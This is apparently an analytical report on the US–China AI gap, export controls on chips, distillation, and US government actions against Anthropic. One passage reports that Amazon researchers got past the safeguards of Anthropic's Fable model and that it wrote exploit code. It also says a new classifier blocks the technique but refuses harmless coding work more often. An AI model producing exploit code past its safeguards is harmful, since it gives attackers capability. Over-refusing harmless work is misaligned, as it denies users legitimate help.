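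Benchmark scores are noisy, so Epoch re-estimated them on many random resamples of the results. It counted an open-weight model as having plausibly caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5 percent of the resamples. By this generous standard, the average gap was four months. When the open-weight model had to score higher outright, the average gap was six months.

An earlier Epoch study put the gap at three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025, so the gap has since widened slightly. The true gap is probably larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and closed companies don't always release their best models. The gap also varies by task. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

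AI developers can come close to the leading model with far less computing power than the leader used. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released the open-weight Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, less than six months after OpenAI released GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the index, compared with 150 for GPT-5, and used less than a tenth of the training compute, although Epoch calls its estimate of GPT-5's compute speculative. Better algorithms and distillation could both help explain the difference. Either way, a government that wants to keep a capability scarce cannot rely on the high cost of developing it first.

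However, capability spreads this way only if developers publish their models' weights. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so a decision in Beijing to end their releases would probably widen the four-month gap. That gap measures how fast capability spreads while governments allow the releases.

### Trends can break

A growth rate describes the past, and an important one changed abruptly in 2026. In November, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported its models' log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of unseen text. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability assigned to the correct next piece rose from 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 47 percent for the model producing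 the mathematics.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these data for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They fitted two straight lines to the results from 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, and found a break in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Anyone who had extended the earlier line at the end of 2025 would have been badly wrong within months.

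Thirteen data points from one company are not many, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. The AI blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but considers it possible. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and a smaller part to AI automating the work. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), gives a similar explanation in *gw's Shortform*, saying that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, using computing power that was already available. If so, the sudden drop came partly from clearing a backlog, and the new rate may not last.

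Loss also does not measure a large part of progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training. He compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. IT之家 reports that they had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index.

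That improvement is part of a change in trend that began earlier. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in September 2024. The top score on Epoch's index then began to rise by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Progress sped up around that time on three of the four measures that Epoch AI examined. On the fourth, a coding test with tight limits on attempts and tools, progress followed a single straight line.

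The proposed explanations for both breaks involve research bets inside companies, some of which took years to produce results, and none involves a government decision. This supports the view that companies or technology matter more than states, but it also weakens the worked example, because a steady rate of 1.9 or even 3 times a year leaves out long pauses and sudden jumps.

### What simultaneous invention misses

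Those bets may also matter little if several laboratories would have found the same methods anyway. Barnett and colleagues made this argument using inventions such as aluminium smelting and the jet engine, and there are newer examples in AI. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous writer, separates the capabilities index by company and finds that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. The writer suspects that both sped up because of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which reached Anthropic later, whereas METR attributes most of Anthropic's speed-up to AI helping with research. Another example is Microsoft's MAI-2 base model, which scores 0.819 on OpenAI's own test of loss, about the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

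This is decent evidence that no single company is necessary. But Hall and Héroult worked without knowing of each other, whereas AI laboratories buy the same chips, hire each other's staff and read the same papers. Google researchers chose to publish the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017. Microsoft used OpenAI's method of dividing up text. When rivals get similar results after copying from a common source, those results are little evidence of what would have happened without it.

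People also don't always discover ideas as soon as they could. OpenAI's post says that deep learning researchers have often missed simple insights for years. Historians notice simultaneous discoveries more readily than those made decades after they became possible, so a list of simultaneous inventions makes progress look more automatic than it is.

One company's restraint can also change who leads. Anthropic held back its model Mythos from February to June 2026, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later estimated that the delay had probably lost the company a significant part of its lead of several months. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post about the company's promises to slow down, recounts the episode and notes that outsiders cannot check the dates of Anthropic's more recent delay. If Amodei is right, frontier AI kept advancing while Anthropic's lead shrank.

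The argument has a larger gap when applied to governments. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are all American companies under American law. We can't infer what would happen if Washington stopped all four at once from the fact that any one of them could replace another.

An American halt could delay the frontier by more than the four to six months by which followers elsewhere lag. Followers would carry on, but those who learn from the leader's papers and distil its models would lose that source when the leader stopped. They might reach its last position within months, but to go further they would need their own ideas, their own money and enough chips.

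## What have American chip controls changed in China?

Countries that trail in AI need enough chips to overtake the leader, and since October 2022 the US government has tried to limit China's supply through export controls. These controls are the clearest test of one great power's influence on AI, because one government restricted a specific input on known dates and published its reasons. Researchers can measure how far Chinese models trail American ones and estimate how much of the gap is due to the controls.

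### What Washington restricted

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first controls in October 2022, restricting sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. BIS later described the aim as limiting China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to manufacture chips critical for military advantage. The chip restrictions reduce the compute that Chinese developers can buy in the short term, while those on equipment slow the growth of a domestic industry that could replace the imports.

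The 2022 rules judged a chip partly by how fast it exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia could comply by selling China versions with slower links. In October 2023, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains, BIS replaced that criterion with performance density, which relates a chip's computing performance to its size, so slower links no longer helped. BIS also extended its licence requirements to 43 countries to stop chips reaching China through third parties.

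In December 2024 BIS added high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip's processor, to its export controls. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, the controls now also aimed to impair China's own semiconductor industry. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, needs this memory too, so a shortage can limit its output even when it has enough processors.

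The departing Biden administration went much further in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide and set allocations by country. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that BIS warned at the same time that anyone using Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked violating American regulations.

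### The H200 reversal

In December 2025 President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip one generation behind its best. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made this formal by moving licence applications from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. The terms included a 25 percent tariff, a cap on volume and independent testing. Buyers also had to screen their own customers to keep banned firms from using the chips remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

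Supporters of such sales, among them Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argue that tighter controls push China towards self-reliance, while sales keep it dependent on American hardware. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study of the controls, calls this a bet that dependence will turn into leverage. Opponents feared that the sales would give China too much. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected that the chips would let Chinese laboratories build supercomputers comparable to the best American ones, though training would cost about 50 percent more.

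Beijing then kept most of the chips out. *Two Can Play at That Game*, by the pseudonymous writer Jordamøn (2026), reports that Chinese customs agents were told to block H200s in the same month that BIS published its rule. The two governments set incompatible terms, since Washington required the chips to stay in China while Beijing told firms to use Nvidia chips only abroad. In April the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China.

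Chinese companies still wanted H200s. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million of them for their own data centres in Southeast Asia, but BIS returned the applications without acting on them, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Inside China, Beijing's decision mattered more than Washington's. Chinese data centres would have had about as many H200s in early 2026 if Trump had left the ban in place as they did after he lifted it.

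### Renting instead of buying

From 2023, firms headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips anywhere, but they could apparently rent time on them in other countries. As a result, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose rapidly up the list of AI chip importers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now says that such renting was always illegal, which surprised many of the companies doing it.

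BIS released an interim final rule against the practice on 16 November 2026. A supplier now needs a licence to send chips to any data centre outside the United States that gives Chinese-owned companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of peak speed weighted by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100, a leading chip from 2022, counts for 15,832 units, so the limit is about 758 H100s. Suppliers must find out who their customers' customers are, and if a data centre won't tell them, BIS presumes they know it is over the limit.

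The rule also targets smuggling by requiring licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Exporters do not need a licence if the buyer is headquartered in the United States and they report the shipments monthly. The rule will also make it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made at foreign factories, such as those of TSMC and Samsung.

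How much changes depends on enforcement. Chinese firms can still rent computing capacity from data centres in Virginia. They also need no licence for "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which video to show next. A loose reading of that exemption could exempt a lot of computing. DayOne, which runs the two largest data-centre sites in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69 percent of its revenue from a short-video company that ChinaTalk thinks is probably ByteDance. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also raises a legal doubt, because BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity was outside its regulations.

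### How much compute got through

Researchers count compute in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match a given mix of chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. The 90 percent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The low end is based on indictments and press investigations, which presumably miss a lot of smuggling.

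ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips made up a fifth of China's compute in November 2026, but a third of the compute usable for training the most advanced models, because rented chips sit in larger clusters. The Institute for Progress estimates that rented compute makes up nearly a quarter of the supply and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*.

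These shares depend on a total that nobody knows well. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* arrived at 2.8 million H100-equivalents both by counting chips and by working back from what Chinese models need, but describes the figure as reliable only to within an order of magnitude. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports a later estimate by the Institute for Progress of 4.6 million for 2026 and 8.8 million for 2027. Even if these estimates are far off, China clearly got a substantial part of its compute by routes that Washington either banned but didn't stop or left open until November 2026. Because the controls have been this leaky, their record so far doesn't show what strict controls would do.

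### How far behind are Chinese models?

Every model to lead the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3 in September 2025, close to the 146.8 of OpenAI's o3, released about five months earlier. But the margin of error on Qwen3-Max's score runs from 139.8, about the level of OpenAI's tiny GPT-5 nano, to 153.2, above GPT-5.2. The average is more reliable than a single comparison, which can easily be wrong by months.

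In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro with a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. In this method, a model of capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−(θ−δ)</sup>). CAISI estimated the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, then compared the trend lines of the best American and Chinese models. It found a gap of about eight months, whereas the tests DeepSeek chose gave a gap of about two months.

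Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models diverged further when Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It beat the leading American models at front-end coding on Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said the race had been reset, and Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* estimated that a gap of a couple of weeks remained.

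A week later, the British and American government testers UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports the British institute's broader estimate that leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

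The gap between the top Chinese and American models has probably grown since. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that in August the top Chinese models scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, three points below Claude Opus 5. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* later reported scores of 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 65 for Claude Fable 5.2, and cited estimates that Chinese models lag by up to nine months. The top Chinese score fell partly because the index had added tests on which Chinese models do worse.

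President Trump has claimed that the United States leads China in AI by a year or more. His former AI adviser David Sacks put the lead at six to nine months, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Sacks's estimate is closer to the published measurements, though the widest gap Epoch AI recorded exceeds a year.

### Why the measures disagree

The measured gap between American and Chinese models depends most on the choice of test. On a public set of science questions, CAISI scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 96 percent and DeepSeek V4 at 90 percent. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent and DeepSeek V4 scored 44 percent. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment compared many models and found that Chinese ones lagged by four to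 six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

The units used to report the gap between American and Chinese models can also mislead. According to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), Stanford's widely repeated gap of 2.7 percent compares Arena ratings of 1,503 and 1,464. A 39-point difference on that scale means that voters prefer the higher-rated model about 56 percent of the time. The percentage means very little, because adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink it without changing any votes. On a similar scale used by CAISI, GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek V4 by 460 points, which means it had more than twelve times the odds of solving a given task. Two models can seem nearly equal to people asking everyday questions and still differ greatly on hard tasks.

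Estimates of the American lead also depend on how models are dated. Epoch AI counts from public release, but American companies often hold back their best models for months, so ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the lead. Researchers can compare a Chinese model with the next American model above it, the next one below it, or a smooth trend line. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* points out that the first two methods will overstate or understate the gap because models come out at irregular intervals. For 2026 as a whole, six to nine months seems the best-supported range.

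### Why so much compute buys so little time

Leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, by the Institute for Progress's estimate. That sounds like more than a six-month advantage. If the leader's compute grows by a factor of g each year, the leader passed the follower's present level t years ago, where g<sup>t</sup> equals the ratio between them. So:

t = ln(ratio) / ln(g)

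Epoch AI finds that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year. At that rate, a sixteenfold advantage in compute amounts to a lead of 21 months. But algorithms improve too, so the lead in capability should be shorter. The Institute for Progress estimates it at about 13 months, based on how capability has grown with compute in the past. This implies growth of about thirteenfold a year, a plausible rate for effective compute, which also counts improvements in algorithms.

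Thirteen months is still twice the observed lag. The institute attributes the difference to distillation, which it thinks recovers about 6.5 months. In the formula, halving the lag is equivalent to quadrupling Chinese compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reached a compatible conclusion from published experiments, that distillation probably makes a laboratory's compute go several times further but can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage. Both the institute and Epoch AI call the evidence thin.

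American developers now use more than half their computing resources for reinforcement learning and related methods. A developer that is behind can skip much of this work by training its model on a stronger model's answers. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent after it trained on 800,000 examples written by the company's best model. Anthropic says that five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Anthropic has an interest in this claim, since it competes with these firms and wants Congress to outlaw the practice, but Chinese models measurably resemble American ones and sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT.

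Chinese developers also save money by buying training data that has become cheap and adopting methods others have proved. ChinaTalk estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without any such help, so Trump's "year or more" would be about right if China could not copy. American companies are trying to prevent copying by hiding their models' reasoning and blocking suspicious accounts. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data collected by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defences hold, a decision by two or three companies may widen the gap as much as any chip rule.

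Some in China think copying has its own drawbacks. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models, reportedly because distillation could at best keep narrowing the gap and would make it hard to pull ahead. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* compares this to the experience of the Soviet Union, which copied American chips one for one and stayed in second place.

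### Would China have the chips without the controls?

There is good evidence that the controls limit China's chip production. The Council on Foreign Relations study finds that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for about a hundred times as much in total. Chinese factories would presumably be more advanced without the equipment rules, which the Netherlands and Japan also apply. The Chinese supplier CXMT has begun making a type of memory that South Korean firms first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output works.

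However, the controls created only part of the gap. According to Heffernan, Goldman Sachs projected that the big American cloud companies would spend $764 billion on AI infrastructure and related items in 2026, against $102 billion for China's major firms. Even if both could buy the same chips at the same prices, the Americans would buy more than seven times as many. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese AI companies lack capital as well as compute. The two shortages are hard to separate, because firms can't spend money on chips that no one is allowed to sell them, and investors hesitate to fund laboratories that can't get chips.

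The lag between China's best model and America's may also be a poor measure of the controls' effect. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* argues that stopping a single training run is harder than slowing an entire industry. A company can gather enough chips to train one excellent model but still have too few to run experiments or serve customers. If so, the controls affect how widely China can use AI more than how good its best model is.

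Critics reply that the controls have strengthened the industry they were meant to hold back. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* describes DeepSeek's efficient R1 model as a product of scarcity, and American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* says that American firms pay compliance costs and may lose market share to foreign rivals. Huawei's share of the Chinese market for AI processors roughly doubled in two years, to a fifth in 2025. Freedom Bunker's *China’s Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that after the November 2026 rule, Tencent considered moving up to half of a planned 30 billion yuan ($4.2 billion) of Nvidia spending to Chinese suppliers. The bank UBS thinks domestic companies could supply nearly 90 percent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 percent in 2025.

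Chinese chipmakers' share of the domestic market can rise even as China's total supply of new chips falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China buys 40 domestic chips and 60 foreign ones. If foreign sales drop to 5 and domestic output rises to 45, the domestic share goes from 40 to 90 percent, but the country gets half as many new chips. Something like this may be happening, since Tencent's total spending in 2027 looks likely to fall below this year's. Its president, Martin Lau, said the new rule "sets everyone back in China".

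It is also doubtful that Beijing would have relied on American chips if Washington had allowed it. China set up its first national semiconductor fund in 2014, eight years before the controls, and rejected the H200 when the chip was available to it. The controls did change the behaviour of companies such as Tencent, which preferred Nvidia chips for as long as they could get them.

### Two policies, four outcomes

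Rhodium Group compares two directions for American policy. In one, Trump strikes a deal that lets Chinese firms rent compute from American cloud companies. In the other, the administration and Congress enforce the remote-access rule, stop smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. In both, the outcome for 2030 depends on whether China can expand its own chip production. The table gives Rhodium's ratios of American to Chinese compute and converts them into months with the formula above, first for raw training compute (fivefold growth) and then for effective compute (thirteenfold).

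| Policy, year and Chinese chip production | Ratio | Months at 5× | Months at 13× |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal, 2027 | 7 | 15 | 9 |
| Deal, 2030, weak production | 5 | 12 | 8 |
| Deal, 2030, strong production | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| No strict enforcement, 2027 | 6 | 13 | 8 |
| Strict enforcement, 2027 | 12 | 19 | 12 |
| Strict enforcement, 2030, weak production | 17 | 21 | 13 |
| Strict enforcement, 2030, strong production | 5 | 12 | 8 |

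If compute grows fourfold a year, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, the sixfold ratio equals 15 to 16 months of growth and the twelvefold ratio 21 to 22 months. None of these figures is a forecast of how far Chinese models lag American ones, and distillation would shorten that lag. The figures are also based on the growth rate for single training runs, but a country's total compute grows more slowly.

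Doubling the ratio in 2027 would add only about five months to the lead at fivefold annual growth, or three at thirteenfold. ChinaTalk's model of the remote-access rule shows effects of a similar size, with each tenth of China's rented compute that the rule actually stops delaying China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. Anthropic hopes for a larger effect, arguing that ending both distillation and the evasion of chip controls could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. A 12-month lead is consistent with Rhodium's highest ratio. At thirteenfold growth, however, a 24-month lead would require a ratio of 169, so it would need something else, such as AI that speeds up its developers' research.

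By 2030 the ratio is five both under strict enforcement with strong Chinese production and under a deal with weak production. If strict enforcement causes the strong production, Washington will have given up years of sales without raising the ratio. If production grows at the same rate either way, enforcement raises the ratio from five to 17 when production is weak and from three to five when it is strong. Equal growth looks more realistic for the next few years, because Chinese chipmakers already have more orders than they can fill. They are short of equipment and memory, and extra money from Tencent cannot quickly fix that.

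## Do governments or companies decide inside the United States and China?

American and Chinese companies, including Nvidia and Alibaba, wanted the chip trade that their governments restricted. Nvidia wanted to sell the H200 and Alibaba wanted to use it, but neither got what it wanted. Officials can stop hardware at a border, but the companies that build AI models are harder to control because they know more about their products than any official does and can change them quickly. If these companies can ignore their governments when it matters, the United States and China can't decide much about the future of AI, however strong each is against the other.

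Ian Bremmer, who coined the word "technopolar", made a strong version of this claim in a *Foreign Affairs* essay that Segal quotes. He wrote that technology companies "exercise a form of sovereignty" over digital space, beyond the reach of regulators. Segal gives some reasons to take the idea seriously for AI. The leading laboratories understand the technology better than regulators do. They could set safety standards before governments write any, or cut a weaker state off from their models during a dispute over taxes. But sovereignty usually means final authority over a territory, and if companies had that authority, they would at least sometimes win a serious dispute with their own government.

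### An order that bound nobody

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Such a model helps defenders repair software but could also help attackers break into it. The Trump administration had promised to keep regulation away from AI, yet it became more interested in testing models before release. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government's testing centre, CAISI, early access to their models. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated similar older agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

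Officials disagreed about whether to go further. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft of an executive order would have made the review compulsory, and a later one allowed 90 days for it. President Trump was due to sign a draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, says his former AI adviser David Sacks had reportedly raised concerns.

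The order that Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), was milder. It has the director of the National Security Agency use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which systems are "covered frontier models". Developers can let the government use such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it, and can choose those partners together with officials. The order also states that none of this authorises compulsory licensing. Up to this point the dispute was mostly inside the government, and the officials who wanted less control had won.

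### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and was released to the public, while Mythos has fewer and was released to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everybody.

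The trouble had started when researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Sacks, defending the government, described this as enabling a cyber weapon. He said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused.

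Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that it had received only verbal evidence. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Amazon and the government had the same report and could repeat the test.

Commerce has not published the order, so its legal basis is not fully known. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks it was probably an "is informed" letter, which lets the department require an export licence immediately, without public consultation. Commerce had used such letters before to stop chip sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says the method is not new but calls the order's breadth unprecedented.

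Export law is hard to apply to AI models. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner in California can count as exporting it to that person's country. This rule could cover a foreign engineer with access to a model's weights, but customers never receive the weights. They only send questions to Anthropic's servers and get answers. Rozenshtein notes that export controls have not traditionally applied to such remote use, which is why the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend them. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the Biden administration's diffusion rule would have created a control category for weights, but Trump's officials rescinded it.

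These doubts barely helped Anthropic, because it complied the same evening. A company can challenge an order in court, but it loses its customers while it waits. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos again, in a letter quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

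In return, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reports that it blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also refuses harmless coding work more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its models and their safeguards, quick reports of misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if the company failed to meet its obligations, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

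The government clearly prevailed, though it won less than Anthropic's list of promises suggests. Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years and was already doing some of what it promised. Officials also had a reason to settle, because a long ban on a leading model could have damaged confidence in the whole American industry.

Customers lost access to Fable for 19 days, a short time compared with an American lead over China of six to nine months. The letter may have had a larger effect on OpenAI. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news, and Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the company as acting under pressure. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

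The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the programme is now voluntary in name only. The centre is a political opponent of the administration, but OpenAI's announcement supports the centre's account of the GPT-5.6 launch. OpenAI might have complied even without the example of Anthropic, because it had already agreed to government testing.

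Officials finished the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), or by October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Emil Michael, a senior official on the White House's AI task force, has said that the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate", according to Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*. Companies therefore have to guess what cooperation requires, which gives officials more power than a published rule would.

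Even so, the government left a great deal to the companies. On 29 September Trump and senior executives of six firms signed an accord on how to control frontier models. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, check those controls internally, hire an outside evaluator and have an independent board committee oversee the work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves.

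### The Pentagon and "all lawful uses"

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about how the military could use a model it already had. In a court petition summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says the department began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy, then demanded that September that the company allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the Pentagon would not accept those two.

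On 4 March 2026, according to the petition, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Contractors could no longer use its technology in their work for the department. Anthropic sued over each designation in a different court and got opposite results.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
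| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September) |
| Result | A permanent ban on using this designation | The Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its contracts |

The difference in wording explains much of the conflict, because an American company with a principled objection is hard to describe as an "adversary" but is certainly a "person." Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) points out that the appeals court distinguished the California decision rather than rejecting it. Under the appeals court's reading, what Anthropic does to its models matters regardless of its reasons.

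The courts also disagreed about the facts. The California judge found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. The majority in Washington thought the designation followed from the company's refusal of a contract term, not from its public statements on safety. It accepted that the Pentagon had skipped a required procedure but called the error harmless.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could be used against any contractor. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three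 major cases since 2018.

So far the Pentagon has not obtained Claude without conditions, and Anthropic has lost the Pentagon as a customer. But the Pentagon had other suppliers. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems the day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress. One company's refusal has little effect on what an army can do if a rival will sell it something similar. If all the leading companies had refused the same two uses, the Pentagon would have had to compel one of them, build its own model or go without. The designation makes a joint refusal less likely, because every company can see what happened to Anthropic after it refused.

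### Nvidia's chief executive

The government's role in Nvidia's choice of leader is harder to judge. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in November 2026 after reports about his personal conduct, some of which raised national security questions. The board reinstated him less than two weeks later, on 23 November. NPR reported in *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026) that President Trump claimed credit. The board cited input from the US government when it said his return posed no national security risk.

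No public record shows the government using a legal power here, and a president has no general authority to appoint a company's chief executive. But the government decides which chips Nvidia may sell abroad, so the company's board would want to know what officials thought before bringing back someone whose departure had raised security questions.

Trump's claim is weak evidence of influence, since presidents like to take credit for popular decisions. The board's statement is better evidence, but it shows only that Huang probably would not have returned if officials had called him a risk. It doesn't show that officials brought him back, because the directors may have wanted him anyway. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, but lawmakers signalled that they would keep investigating.

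### Beijing's instruments

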